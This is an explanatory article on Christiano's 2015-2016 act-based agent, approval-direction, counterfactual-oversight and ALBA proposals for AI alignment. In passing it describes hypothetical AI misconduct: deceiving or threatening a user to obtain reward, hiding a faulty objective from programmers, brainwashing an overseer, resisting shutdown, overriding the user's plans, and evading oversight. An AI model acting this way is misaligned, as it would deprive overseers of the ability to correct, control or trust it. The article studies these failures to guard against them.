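# Act-based agents and bootstrapping schemes for aligned learning systems, 2015 to 2016

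## What problem were these proposals meant to solve?

Act-based agents and ALBA are two designs for artificial intelligence that the computer scientist Paul Christiano published on his blog in 2015 and 2016. An act-based agent chooses each action according to what its user would want it to do next, rather than pursuing a long-term goal of its own. ALBA, short for algorithm learning by bootstrapped approval-maximization, trains such agents in steps, with each trained agent helping people oversee the training of a slightly stronger one. Both designs belong to the field Christiano then called AI control, which most researchers now call AI alignment. *Scalable AI control* (Christiano, 2015) describes the problem as getting AI systems to do what people want, as well as the systems' abilities allow. It also defines the problem more exactly, as reducing the gap between how well AI systems can serve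 human values and how well they can serve other values.

That there might be such a gap at all is not obvious, and the reason for expecting one lies in how machines learn.

### Learning from a score

A learning system is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Usually it is a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers in small steps to improve some score. In supervised learning, the data are examples with the right answer attached, such as photographs labelled "cat" or "dog", and the score measures how well the system's answers match. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a number called the reward instead of a right answer, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. For a system learning a video game, the reward might be the points on the screen.

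Christiano used "reinforcement learning" much more broadly than most people. In his post *Reinforcement learning and linguistic convention*, he applied it to any method in which the objective is given as numerical rewards that the algorithm actually receives, which includes most of modern machine learning. Supervised learning is then the special case in which the information the algorithm receives does not depend on what it does. His claims about reinforcement learning therefore often apply to more methods than the term suggests.

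Someone has to choose the number that the system is trained to maximize. Suppose a city trains a system to route traffic. Residents want to arrive safely and on time, and they want quiet streets and clear routes for ambulances. The city can't measure all of that, but it can measure average journey time or the satisfaction that users report in an app. Either measure works while the system is weak, because the easiest way for it to raise reported satisfaction is to find better routes. A stronger system could earn just as much reward by pushing delays onto people who don't have the app, asking for ratings only after good trips, or pestering users until they give five stars.

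A little arithmetic helps to show when this goes wrong. Write the measured score as M = U + E, where U is what people actually want and E is the error in measuring it. Picking the highest M out of a great many options selects partly for high U and partly for high E. If U and E are independent and both follow bell curves of the same width around zero, then on average half of the winner's score is error. That is wasteful but tolerable, since a harder search still brings more of U. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme successes, the very highest scores consist almost entirely of error, and at some point searching harder stops helping. A system that can influence the measurement itself is likely to be in this worse situation. (So a proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for what people want, does not always fail under strong optimization. It fails where it has loopholes and the optimizer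 is good enough to find them.)

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the example of a learner that plays video games for points. If it finds a glitch that yields very high scores, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the parts of the game that its programmers cared about. They concluded that a more capable system can be less likely to win in the way its programmers intended. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Christiano co-wrote, likewise treated a wrong objective function as one of the main sources of accidents in machine learning.

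Christiano himself was concerned that some tasks lack good measures. He pointed out in *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* (2017) that an autonomous company can train on profit, but that keeping law and order, or helping people understand their own values, is poorly defined or takes a very long time to play out. If machines become excellent at the first kind of task but stay mediocre at the second, which is the gap in his definition, the world will fill up with systems that pursue things nobody particularly wanted.

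### Machine learning in 2015 and early 2016

The best-known results of the time mostly came from training one network on one task. Networks trained on more than a million labelled photographs made fewer mistakes on a standard recognition test than a human volunteer. Other networks learned to translate between languages from pairs of matching sentences. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues listed recent progress in captioning images, playing a wide range of Atari games well, learning a visual concept from a single example, and playing Go.

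The Go program, DeepMind's AlphaGo, combined both kinds of learning. DeepMind first trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it by reinforcement learning in games against itself, and paired the result with a search through possible continuations. AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Christiano published ALBA between the two matches.

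None of these systems could do much outside its own task, though researchers already reused parts of them. A network trained on labelled photographs made a good starting point for other vision problems, and many language programs used lists of numbers, learned from raw text, that represented the meanings of words. But no general-purpose language model could take an instruction in plain English and attempt it. In *Recent AI safety work*, written after his first proposal for approval-directed agents, Christiano called it "highly improbable" that the architectures used in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, could yield human-level performance. He wanted to work out how to make such systems safe anyway.

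Self-supervised pretraining changed this situation from about 2018. In this method, a model learns from raw data without human labels, because the data contain the answers. The training program shows the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The program then adjusts the model to give the actual next word a higher probability, and repeats this over an enormous body of writing. Predicting the last line of a calculation takes some arithmetic, and predicting the reply to an insult takes some knowledge of people, so the model learns a good deal of both without being graded on either.

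Developers then fine-tune the pretrained model, training it further on a much smaller amount of material, such as examples of good answers. Often they also ask people which of two answers is better and fit a reward model to those choices. The reward model is a learned function that predicts how people would score an output, and developers use its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. It is itself a proxy, so the traffic problem returns. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) wrote that the leading AI companies were increasingly focused on generalist agents, systems that plan and act across almost every task a person can do. Ten years earlier, Christiano had to reason about how a machine might learn what people approve of without such a model to examine.

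### Christiano's blog and grant

Christiano was then at the University of California, Berkeley. He finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and went on to OpenAI and then to the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he still defined the problem in much the same way, saying that an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants it to do.

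His blog, "AI control", ran on the publishing site Medium. Its introductory page, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, describes the contents as "speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems" and credits a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on risks from technology. The posts are speculative working notes, and later ones often revise earlier ones.

The grant was for $50,000. According to the project summary, the Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), which the institute put online years after the award, Christiano proposed a middle way between two unsatisfactory arrangements. If a person makes or checks every decision, the system stays under control but becomes slow and expensive as AI improves. If the system pursues a goal by itself, it is fast, but dangerous when the goal is wrong or incomplete. In the middle way,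 the system's behaviour is shaped by what the operator would have done if involved (the "counterfactual" of the title), so the operator need not be there. The grant funded the study of two difficulties this raises: how to avoid harm when the system predicts the operator wrongly, and how an operator can give useful oversight in matters too complex for a person to think through unaided. Act-based agents bear mostly on the first and ALBA on the second.

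The main proposals came out in this order:

- **December 2014:** approval-directed agents, which take the action that their overseer (the person whose judgment decides the score) would rate highest, and a short companion piece on bootstrapping, the use of each agent to help oversee the next.
- **Autumn 2015, probably:** act-based agents, a common name for approval-directed agents and two related designs.
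- **23 February 2016:** ALBA.
- **19 March 2017:** a restatement of the general strategy, with ALBA now as only one way to carry it out.

The autumn date is an inference, because surviving copies of the posts can carry the date of a later import. Christiano's list of the blog's posts puts the act-based piece shortly after one that Taylor and colleagues date to 19 September 2015 and directly before one they date to 28 November. The list is not strictly chronological (*Scalable AI control*, from 5 December, appears far above all three), so the date could be off by some weeks or more.

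### Two requirements

Christiano held his proposals to two demanding standards, and much of ALBA's odd shape comes from trying to meet both.

The aligned system has to be nearly as efficient as the unaligned one. In *Scalable AI control*, a set of slides with the same title as the 2015 post, Christiano (2017) compared a "benchmark AI", which developers build from whatever ingredients work best, with an "aligned analog", which should do nearly as well at nearly the same cost. In *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, he noted that avoiding unsafe AI is easy if cost doesn't matter, since one can build a spreadsheet instead. But if alignment is expensive, developers have a reason to skimp on it, and the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the most risk. Governments could try to forbid this, but Christiano thought this would be hard within one country and harder between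 countries, and he expected the difficulty to grow with the extra cost of alignment. His strict target was for alignment's share of the total cost to shrink towards zero as systems become more powerful. If the unaligned system costs C and alignment adds h(C), then h(C)/C should fall towards zero as C grows.

The method also has to keep working as learning improves, which is what Christiano meant by "scalable". One test is to imagine the learner getting better at maximizing its reward until it picks the highest-scoring output available, and ask whether the method still works. In *Scalable AI control*, he was content with a technique that made future systems 1% harder to deploy. A method that needs an unknown discovery before each new generation of AI is not scalable.

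Two simple methods from the same post fail in opposite ways. In the first, the user presses a button to deliver reward when the system has done a job well. This would be fine for a weak system, but the user loses control as learning improves. A world-class party-planning system trained this way will produce plans that look good to the user, whether or not the party would be any good, and a sufficiently capable system may deceive or threaten the user to get the button pressed. The second method trains a car to copy a human driver. Apart from its practical problems, this is fairly safe, but the car can never drive much better than a person. People take some hundreds of milliseconds to react to brake lights, so a faithful copy adds the same pointless delay, and cars trained differently will outperform it.

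In 2015 Christiano guessed that things would turn out fine without special effort, because people would learn to build systems that do what they want by the time they could build systems that do anything. He compared himself to a car engineer, who keeps thinking about safety even though next year's model will presumably include all reasonable precautions. For the sake of research, he assumed that reinforcement learning, in his broad sense, would stay dominant and that nobody would get better at designing rewards. He considered the first assumption plausible but unlikely and the second implausible. This matters when judging the proposals, because some of their assumptions were a deliberate worst case rather than a forecast.

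A commenter on a later copy of *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* agreed with its research directions but doubted that good outcomes require such strict standards. The commenter thought researchers might spend years looking for a method that meets the standards without finding one or showing that it is impossible, while actual systems turn out to be robust enough. Christiano had already answered in the essay that he saw no fundamental obstacle yet, and that if there is one, understanding it exactly would help people prepare. The underlying disagreement is about how much anyone can settle by argument before strong systems exist, and the commenter was more pessimistic about this than Christiano.

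*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* argues that people in the real world can seldom specify objectives both completely and correctly. This is the standard objection to the obvious alternative, which was to write down a machine's full objective in advance. Mistakes are also hard to repair. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that a learner with a faulty objective has an incentive to hide the fault if it understands that its programmers would fix it, because the fix would make the learner less likely to achieve its current objective.

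Christiano's approach leaves out the long-term goal. In *Abstract approval-direction* (28 November 2015), he compared two designs. In the goal-directed one, someone formulates a utility function U, which measures how good any outcome is, and builds an agent to maximize it. In the other, the agent picks the action a with the highest V(a), which measures how good its human operator would consider that action, upon reflection. V only has to rank the actions open to the agent now, whereas U has to be right about whole futures, including ones that nobody has imagined. However, to use V, the agent must be able to predict a person's considered judgment of those actions.

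## What is an act-based agent?

In 2015, Christiano adopted the name "act-based agent" for three designs he had already discussed separately. He credited the name to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An approval-directed agent takes the action its user would rate highest. An imitation learner does what its user would do in its place, or would tell it to do. A narrow value learner infers the user's immediate goals and serves those. All three rely on the user's short-term instrumental preferences, meaning what the user wants done now as a means to further ends.

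The alternative is to learn the ends themselves. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* (4 October 2015), Christiano described a system at the ambitious extreme. It could go on pursuing the user's goals after the user died or, if humanity disappeared, rebuild the kind of civilization people would want. It would need answers about population ethics, unforeseen technologies and which creatures matter, all subjects on which people are unsure and often contradict themselves. Christiano doubted that there is always one thing a person "really" wants. His example of the narrow extreme was a system that learns that he is trying to schedule an appointment for Tuesday and would rather not inconvenience anyone.

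### One appointment, four agents

Suppose the appointment is with a dentist, and the clinic offers 9:00 or 10:00. Taking 9:00 would force a colleague to move a meeting. A software assistant has to answer the clinic's email, and it can write to the user first.

| Design | What it computes | What it probably does |
|---|---|---|
| Approval-directed agent | The rating the user would give each possible reply | Accepts 10:00, the highest-rated reply |
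| Imitation learner | How likely the user would be to send, or ask for, each reply | Accepts 10:00, much as the user would |
| Narrow value learner | The user's current goals (a Tuesday appointment, no trouble for others), then the action that serves them best | Accepts 10:00, or finds a more convenient slot |
| Goal-directed agent | How good the whole future would be after each reply, according to a fixed objective such as the user's lifelong health | Takes the first step of the best plan, which may or may not involve this dentist |

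In ordinary cases, all four assistants send the same email. Christiano expected this because he very often decides what a piece of software should do next by starting from the end result he wants, so the rules of thumb for the two approaches mostly coincide. The approaches differ when the assistant is unsure of something or can foresee more than its user.

Say the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that the user has an unrecorded commitment at 10:00. The user would rate a 10:00 booking 0.9 if free and 0.1 if busy, so its expected rating is 0.5. If the user would rate a quick question 0.7 either way, the approval-directed agent asks. A literal copy of the user would not ask, because users know their own commitments. This is one reason to prefer an imitating agent that does what the user would *tell* it to do, since a sensible user tells an uncertain assistant to check. The narrow value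 learner will check first if a wrong booking would cause enough trouble, and the goal-directed agent will do so if the answer is worth the delay to its objective.

Now suppose the assistant is much better than its user at planning. The narrow value learner can use that ability to find a slot nobody had thought of and to correct mistakes that the user would recognize as mistakes, but it won't replace the user's plans with wildly different ones. The goal-directed agent might cancel the dentist and start arranging a move to a city with cleaner air, if it calculates that this does more for the user's health.

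### Hugh and Arthur

Christiano first set out approval-direction in his December 2014 post *Approval directed agents*. In the post, a person named Hugh oversees an agent named Arthur. For each available action *a*, Arthur estimates the rating R(*a*) that Hugh would give it if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected R(*a*).

Hugh does not have to rate anything, because Arthur works from a prediction of Hugh's rating. One Hugh can therefore oversee many agents at once. The imagined Hugh can also spend far longer on each decision than would be practical for a real person, and can judge very small decisions. In chess, he might rate Arthur's choices about which lines of play to explore, rather than the final move. A program making billions of such choices, each of which Hugh would endorse after careful thought, could play much better than Hugh.

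Arthur's behavior depends heavily on how Hugh rates actions. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Hugh could fix this by making his ratings reflect how bad the outcomes are. If he gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a collapse and 0.999 for needless caution, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but waiting now has slightly more than 0.999, so Arthur waits. Hugh could also give a high rating only when Arthur knows that the bridge is safe. Christiano thought Hugh should probably do both.

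Arthur's rule differs from maximizing approval over time, because an agent that did that could benefit from changing Hugh into someone who approves of everything. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (March 2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes restated this point, following a 2018 discussion by Abram Demski. The current Hugh would rate the plan "brainwash Hugh" badly, however pleased the brainwashed Hugh would be with it later. Byrnes compared this to a person who takes pride in honesty because someone they admire values it. That person could perhaps trick their idol into thinking them honest, but the idol they imagine would be appalled by the plan.

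The rule describes how Arthur chooses actions and leaves open what happens inside Arthur. To predict Hugh's ratings well, Arthur might need to pursue internal goals, such as finding out some fact. Christiano proposed applying the same rule to these internal decisions, so that Arthur performs a calculation because Hugh would rate performing it highly. An agent organized this way would not search for actions that Hugh overrates by mistake, since Hugh would not approve of the search. Christiano said the most important follow-up question was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed parts. He guessed that the answer depends on how AI develops.

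### How narrow is "narrow"?

Christiano admitted that he could not say exactly what separates act-based agents from traditional goal-directed ones, and he illustrated the difficulty with a machine choosing a chess move on his behalf. He has preferences about the move itself (castling looks best to him), its consequences (he doesn't want to lose the bishop), and the game (he wants to win). He wants to win partly so that people will respect his research team, and he wants that respect, in some remote way, as part of a fulfilling life. He also has more immediate preferences about each step of the thinking that produces the move.

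Many things change at once along the scale from castling to a fulfilling life. Christiano did not know which of these changes matter, where mistakes stop being tolerable, or where learning becomes infeasible.

The example also rules out one tempting definition, that an act-based agent ignores consequences. Castling looks best because of what follows from it. The distinction that works better is who does the looking ahead. *MONA* (2025), which describes a present-day training method built on a similar idea, makes this precise. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that come after it, so training favours any strategy that eventually pays off, whether or not anyone understands it. MONA credits an action only with its own immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action improved future prospects:

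score(*a*) = immediate reward(*a*) + overseer's approval(*a*)

All the foresight in this score comes from the second term. An agent trained on the score can learn to take the first step of a long plan, but only if the step makes sense to the overseer. A strategy that the overseer can't understand gets no extra score, even if it would have worked.

### What "short-term" means

In an online discussion in September 2019, Christiano explained that by a user's short-term preferences he meant short-term preferences *on reflection*, which are the preferences about what happens next that the user would have after thinking for a long time. He did not mean whatever the user would blurt out when asked.

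A commenter illustrated this with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, in response to *List of resolved confusions about IDA*, a post about Christiano's later work by the cryptographer and AI safety writer Wei Dai. AlphaZero's long-term preference, so to speak, is to win. Its short-term preference is the move that its network suggests at a glance. Its short-term preference on reflection is the move it selects after an enormous search through possible continuations. This is still about the next move, but it takes the rest of the game into account.

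Someone else asked whether such an agent would feed people candy, since people like the taste and refuse it only to protect their future health. Christiano thought it would not, because people rank near-term events partly by their later consequences.

Dai had started the exchange by arguing that users make mistakes, and that an agent that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that plans for itself, especially if unaligned AI systems are around to take advantage. Christiano replied that the preferences he meant were less like "start a car company" and more like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". Dai objected that the earlier posts read quite differently, quoting the passage about the appointment for Tuesday, and suspected that a vague notion of short-term preferences let Christiano assume very narrow ones when arguing that the agents are safe and much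 broader ones when arguing that they can compete.

Christiano replied that he had not intended the three designs to exceed their overseer's abilities. They were candidates for distillation, the step in a larger scheme in which a fast agent learns from the judgments of a slower, stronger system. The agent that people finally deploy would have learned from an overseer that was smarter than it and already knew which resources are worth having. He also said that by "preference" he usually meant an idealized one, and that his account of act-based agents was correct if read that way, though he could see why readers found this confusing. At one point he said he had used "narrow" only for value learning, then found that he had also used it for short-term preferences in general.

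The early posts give both Christiano and Dai some support. Arthur's rule from 2014 already had Hugh considering each action at length, and *Abstract approval-direction* has the operator judging "upon reflection", so Christiano did not invent the reflective reading for this argument. *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* rules out pursuing short-term goals wildly different from the user's, as Dai pointed out, but it also lists acquiring resources and staying in control of one's AI systems among the goals that a narrow learner could use all its ingenuity to serve. Dai was right that the posts switch between the two readings, and a reader in 2015 could hardly have worked out the later definition from them.

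The amount of reflection also varied widely. In 2014 Christiano worried that very long thought might change a person's priorities or convince them that they were living in a simulation, so he preferred to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions. By November 2015 he was considering week-long interactions between people and AI systems, because a learner needs judgments that someone has actually made. In 2019 he granted that any process of reflection could fail to capture what a person wants, for example if the person came out of it selfish.

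Whether an agent follows its user's current preferences or the preferences they would have on reflection matters most when the two conflict. In *Corrigibility* (10 June 2017), Christiano wrote that an act-based agent turns off when the overseer presses the off button simply because the overseer prefers it to. Dai pointed out that an agent following reflective preferences could resist the button if it concluded that its user would, after enough thought, prefer it to keep running. Christiano accepted that whether the agent obeys the button depends on the user's preferences on reflection, but added that it might be wise to enforce obedience in all cases to protect against error.

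### Only as much foresight as the user

Christiano conceded that all three designs have a fundamental drawback: they have only as much foresight as their user. He thought this was also, in a sense, why they are robust, though whether errors are as harmless as he believed is disputed. In the 2014 post's example, the quality of Arthur's decisions is the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's, because Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both. An approval-directed chess program plays the moves Hugh would think are good, which may differ from the moves an ideal program would play.

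Present-day versions still have this drawback. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends step-by-step approval as a way to reduce the exploitation of flawed rewards. In its example, a coding agent writes test cases for a program, and an overseer wouldn't rate easily exploited tests highly, even without noticing the exploit, because such tests look less useful than tests with good coverage. The paper also warns that a naive implementation might produce agents that can't plan long-term, which would rule out many of the uses people want.

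For the agents to behave wisely, Christiano wrote, their users have to be roughly their intellectual peers. He thought this more realistic than it sounds, for three reasons:

- Users can draw on all the technology they have, including other act-based agents.
- Users don't have to be as quick as the agent. It seemed fine to him if a person took a few days to make or evaluate a decision that the agent makes in a few seconds.
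- Users can delegate the judging to people they trust, such as engineers at Google, as they already do today.

He thought people would need to keep up, at most, until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable, by which time current thinking about AI would be obsolete.

In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano argued that to guide an agent's choice well enough, the judge needs to know everything the agent knows, but does not need to know more. Suppose one of two boxes contains a diamond, and the agent's evidence gives box A a 60% chance of holding it. A judge who weighs the same evidence at least as carefully as the agent will favour box A without having to find out where the diamond is. Predicting that verdict leads the agent to the same choice as predicting the diamond's location.

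But an agent becomes harder to judge as it gets faster and more capable. If the agent makes a decision every five seconds and a person needs three days to evaluate one, the person can check about one decision in 50,000, and the agent has to predict the person's verdict on the rest. Worse, some decisions may depend on ideas that the person does not have. Byrnes imagined an AI inventing new nanotechnology and considering a plan to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". A learned copy of today's supervisor can't evaluate that plan, because the supervisor doesn't know what the phrase means. Byrnes rejected Christiano's methods for solving this problem and did not claim to have a solution.

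Delegation runs into the same limit, since the engineers at Google are people too. Of the three remedies, only help from other AI systems can improve along with the agents. *Concrete approval-directed agents*, a more detailed proposal by Christiano, uses "efficacy" for the hope that, with enough help from additional approval-directed agents, a human operator can evaluate proposals as if she were as smart as those agents. Christiano noted that a person plus an AI is trivially as smart as the AI, but he needed something stronger. The person and AI together have to learn to evaluate an agent's explanations without an outside signal of which evaluations were right, because all direction must ultimately come from the operator.

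A crude model shows why agents must improve in steps. It puts ability on a single scale, with an unaided person at 10. Under that person's oversight, agents of ability 8, 10 and 50 make decisions of quality 8, 10 and 10, so any ability above 10 is wasted. If a person assisted by a trustworthy agent of ability 10 can judge at 12, the pair can oversee an agent of ability 12, which can help a person judge at 14, and so on. This process continues only while the assisted person judges better than the assistant could alone. Nobody can skip straight to an agent of ability 50, because a person would need assistants of nearly that ability to check its work, and nobody has yet overseen the training of such assistants.

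Christiano outlined this bootstrapping process in 2014, when he suggested that an agent, Arthur, could advise its human overseer, Hugh, or could oversee a more powerful successor. A year later he wrote that if people can form very sophisticated plans with the help of AI assistants, then assistants that serve only short-term goals may be all people need. But in *Concrete approval-directed agents* he said that, as far as he knew, nobody had studied bootstrapping.

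## How was a machine supposed to learn human judgment?

Bootstrapping has to start from an agent that can already predict its overseer's judgment, at least in simple matters. Christiano treated this as an ordinary prediction problem in which the agent is given a situation and a possible action, and guesses what a particular person would say about it.

How a programmer sets up the problem depends on which statements the predictor can judge. Christiano's easy case in *Approval directed agents* was a system that can assign a probability to any English sentence. The programmer can ask it in English how Hugh would rate each action, and only has to rewrite the question to replace Hugh with a wiser overseer. A system at the other extreme can judge only mathematically exact statements. Someone would then have to define Hugh's considered opinion as an algorithm, and Christiano was "pretty hesitant"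 about his own attempts to do so.

A system that generalizes from labelled examples is a harder case than plain English, and the closest to the machine learning of 2014. Hugh can rate any action Arthur took or could have taken at any earlier moment, and Arthur's model adjusts. Arthur eventually learns that "approval" means whatever rating Hugh will enter later. Christiano thought this might be fine with appropriate caution, but he wouldn't have used it where the stakes were high.

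In a small example from his own programming, one of his functions used a crude rule to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his labels. The program could then have followed the model's prediction, or prompted him to choose when the prediction was uncertain. He would never have had to write down what makes a method good. But he noted that there is much more data about what leads to what than about what a user approves of.

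### The counterfactual loop

A predictor of judgments needs some real judgments to learn from, and a person's time is expensive. Christiano's solution was to keep the person in a "counterfactual loop". Each time the system needs feedback on a decision, it goes through these steps:

1. It flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a small probability, say 0.001%, or one time in 100,000.
2. On heads, it consults a person and supplies the relevant context. The person can answer long after the decision.
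3. On tails, it consults nobody.
4. In both cases, it predicts what the person would eventually say if the coin came up heads, and it acts as if the person had really said that.

Over a million decisions, the expected number of consultations is 1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10. At five seconds per decision, the agent needs about 58 days to make a million decisions. At three days per evaluation, the person needs about 30 days for ten evaluations, so one person can keep up.

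The coin also makes the sample representative. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano compared the loop with the usual way of building a supervised learner, which is to label some data, train on it and then deploy the result. Such a learner can go wrong because the world changes, or because it picked up a coincidence in the training data. A purchasing program might learn to buy from any supplier with a long name, if those suppliers happened to be reliable in the labelled cases. In the loop, the labelled cases are a random sample of the decisions the system faces, and the coin picks them after the system has chosen. If the system can't predict the coin, the cases it trains on can't differ noticeably from the rest. Christiano had previously doubted that training with people could be part of the *definition* of correct behavior for a sophisticated system, and the loop largely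 removed that doubt.

This guarantee concerns averages, however. If a system makes a terrible mistake in one decision out of 1,000, it will make about 1,000 of them in a million decisions, but ten random consultations have only about a 1% chance of catching even one. Christiano suggested remedies in other posts. In high-stakes settings, Hugh could sometimes make Arthur consult him even when Arthur is right about what he wants, so that Arthur will also ask when it is confident but wrong. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano also allowed a second AI system to trigger a consultation when it suspects an error, which helps only if that system can recognize the rare mistakes.

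Ten answers are also far too few to teach a machine from scratch what someone thinks about a complicated subject. Christiano expected a sophisticated system to get most of what it needs from elsewhere. If he hears someone say "Please be careful with those boxes", he can expect them to object to any plan that involves dropping the boxes, throwing them or standing on them. He already knows what a fall does to a box and why people ask for care, so he doesn't need examples of dropped boxes labelled "bad". A machine with that kind of knowledge would need a few real answers to learn how this overseer evaluates its decisions, but not an example of every mistake. A weaker machine might have to consult people regularly, though many similar machines could share the answers.

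Christiano's other reason for keeping some real consultations was that a person who steps in once a century may forget what the job is. He considered this a very weak requirement, since one person could oversee thousands of machines and review a few decisions a day.

Suppose a trading system buys any asset whose expected price is higher tomorrow than today. This rule could lead it to buy an asset that the authorities then freeze, or one that causes a political scandal. With the loop, the system can decline a purchase because it predicts its overseer would object, even if nobody thought of the problem beforehand. If the predictor is strong, any failure is either a wrong prediction or a mistake that would also have happened with real human oversight. Christiano argued that even a weak predictor has an advantage over a system with the wrong goal, because it may miss things a real overseer would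 have caught but does not have different preferences from the overseer.

He thought good enough predictors would certainly exist by the time AI is broadly human-level, because they never need superhuman ability. He also proposed a test for some settings, such as decisions that people make quickly or under emotional pressure. The test is to record the circumstances of a decision, let people deliberate about it at length, and check whether the AI or a person on the spot better predicted their conclusion. If the AI did, the objection to leaving such decisions to a machine is much weaker.

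But the loop works only if the system cooperates. A flexible system with the goal of excluding people would have many opportunities to do so, and Christiano conceded that the loop doesn't fundamentally change this. It does make close oversight easier, so people can examine detailed plans, including any that would exclude them.

### The case for copying the user

When the system does consult a person, it can ask for a rating or for the action the person would take. Asking for the action leads to imitation.

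Imitation appealed to Christiano because an agent that searches for the highest-rated action may find one that only looks good. He had no concrete scenario in which this was clearly fatal, but he wrote in *In defense of maximization* that he would feel more comfortable with systems that don't apply their ingenuity to exploiting their users. A "copycat", his name for a simple imitation learner, has no such rating to exploit. In *Against mimicry*, he wrote that its main advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it won't devise an elaborate plot to take over the world unless its user would.

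Taylor and colleagues also included robust human imitation among their research topics in 2016. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) answered six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator could cause human extinction, one of which they traced to Christiano himself. They reasoned that a learner under strong pressure to become indistinguishable from people has a safe target, so anyone who expects a disaster should show that every step leading to it is plausible.

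Several common objections to the copycat seemed to Christiano less serious than they look:

- It isn't obvious what a person would do "in the AI's situation", since people don't have wheels or a network connection. But the person can operate the machine by remote control, so that their outputs have the same format as the machine's. If the person can see things that the machine can't, the machine simply predicts as well as it can from its own sensors.
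- The person may be bad at the task. Steering a robot arm by hand, for instance, is very difficult. Christiano suggested that one AI could handle the basic motions while the person directs it. The record of their joint work could then train another AI to string motions together.
- Predicting people seems a roundabout way to solve the problems that people are solving. But a predictor can use ordinary techniques internally. To predict which plan someone will follow, it helps to have a planning algorithm.

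Christiano's answer about clumsy operators also bears on the worry that a copy can never be better than the original. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, he accepted that a plain copy can't outperform its demonstrator, but he pointed out that the demonstrator may have AI assistants. A copy of a person with powerful assistants could far outperform any unaided person. He said it was a big open question whether this approach can use all the ability that AI makes available.

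Many researchers objected, on more practical grounds, that learning someone's goals seems easier and more powerful than learning their policy, the rule that gives their action in every situation. For example, the goal "get to the office by nine" explains most of the turns a commuter makes over a hundred mornings. In *Learn policies or goals?*, Christiano replied that inferring goals and seeking approval complement each other. An agent can infer that its user wants to be at the office by nine and use this to predict which turns the user would approve of.

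### Why the closest mimic always fails

Christiano nevertheless came to think that direct imitation is seriously flawed, because machines can't exactly reproduce what people do in any rich domain. His example is a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds. It can also knock the pile over in a way that looks almost exactly like the human failure.

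| | Stacks in 3 seconds | Stacks in 10 seconds | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Useful robot | 0% | 95% | 5% |
| Useless robot | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Anyone who wants stacked blocks would choose the useful robot. A learner trained to imitate would choose the useless one, if it measures imitation in the usual way. The standard measure of mismatch between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum, over all outcomes x, of

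P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

It is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as Q gives less probability to outcomes that are common under P. It isn't symmetric, so there are two versions to check. Let the robot fail with probability f and stack slowly with probability 1 − f.

When the mismatch is measured from robot to person, P is the robot and Q is the person. The slow stack contributes (1 − f) × log((1 − f) / 0), which is infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, because the person never does. The mismatch is finite only at f = 1, where it equals log(1 / 0.05), or about 3.0 with natural logarithms, so the closest mimic fails every time.

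**From person to robot.** Now P is the person and Q is the robot. The fast stack contributes 0.95 × log(0.95 / 0), which is infinite for every robot, so the measure can't rank them. Suppose a faulty stopwatch gives every robot a 0.1% chance of appearing to stack fast. The fast stack then contributes 0.95 × log(0.95 / 0.001), about 6.51, whatever the robot does the rest of the time. The other term, 0.05 × log(0.05 / f), gets smaller as f grows. The useful robot has f = 0.05 and a total mismatch of 6.51. The useless one again ranks first, with f = 0.999 and a total of 6.36, the lowest possible.

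The result holds even if the person very occasionally stacks slowly. If the person did so once in a million attempts, the closest mimic in either direction would stack the blocks about once in 50,000 attempts. It would copy only the kinds of attempt that the robot can also make, in the same proportions as the person, and nearly all of those attempts fail.

Christiano named two other measures that favour the useless robot. One is the chance that robot and person do the same thing on a given attempt, which is 5% for the useless robot and 0.25% for the useful one. The other is how hard it is to tell the robot's behaviour from the person's, though the result depends on how the observer is scored. Suppose an observer sees one attempt, equally likely to be the person's or the robot's. An observer who only guesses whose it was can be right 97.5% of the time with either robot. If the observer instead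 states a probability and is scored logarithmically, the useless robot is harder to identify.

Imitation was supposed to guarantee that a machine would never do anything the person wouldn't do. Strictly speaking, the useless robot meets that standard, but the useful one violates it on 95% of its attempts. Christiano concluded that an imitator doesn't offer this guarantee in practice and that people shouldn't want it to.

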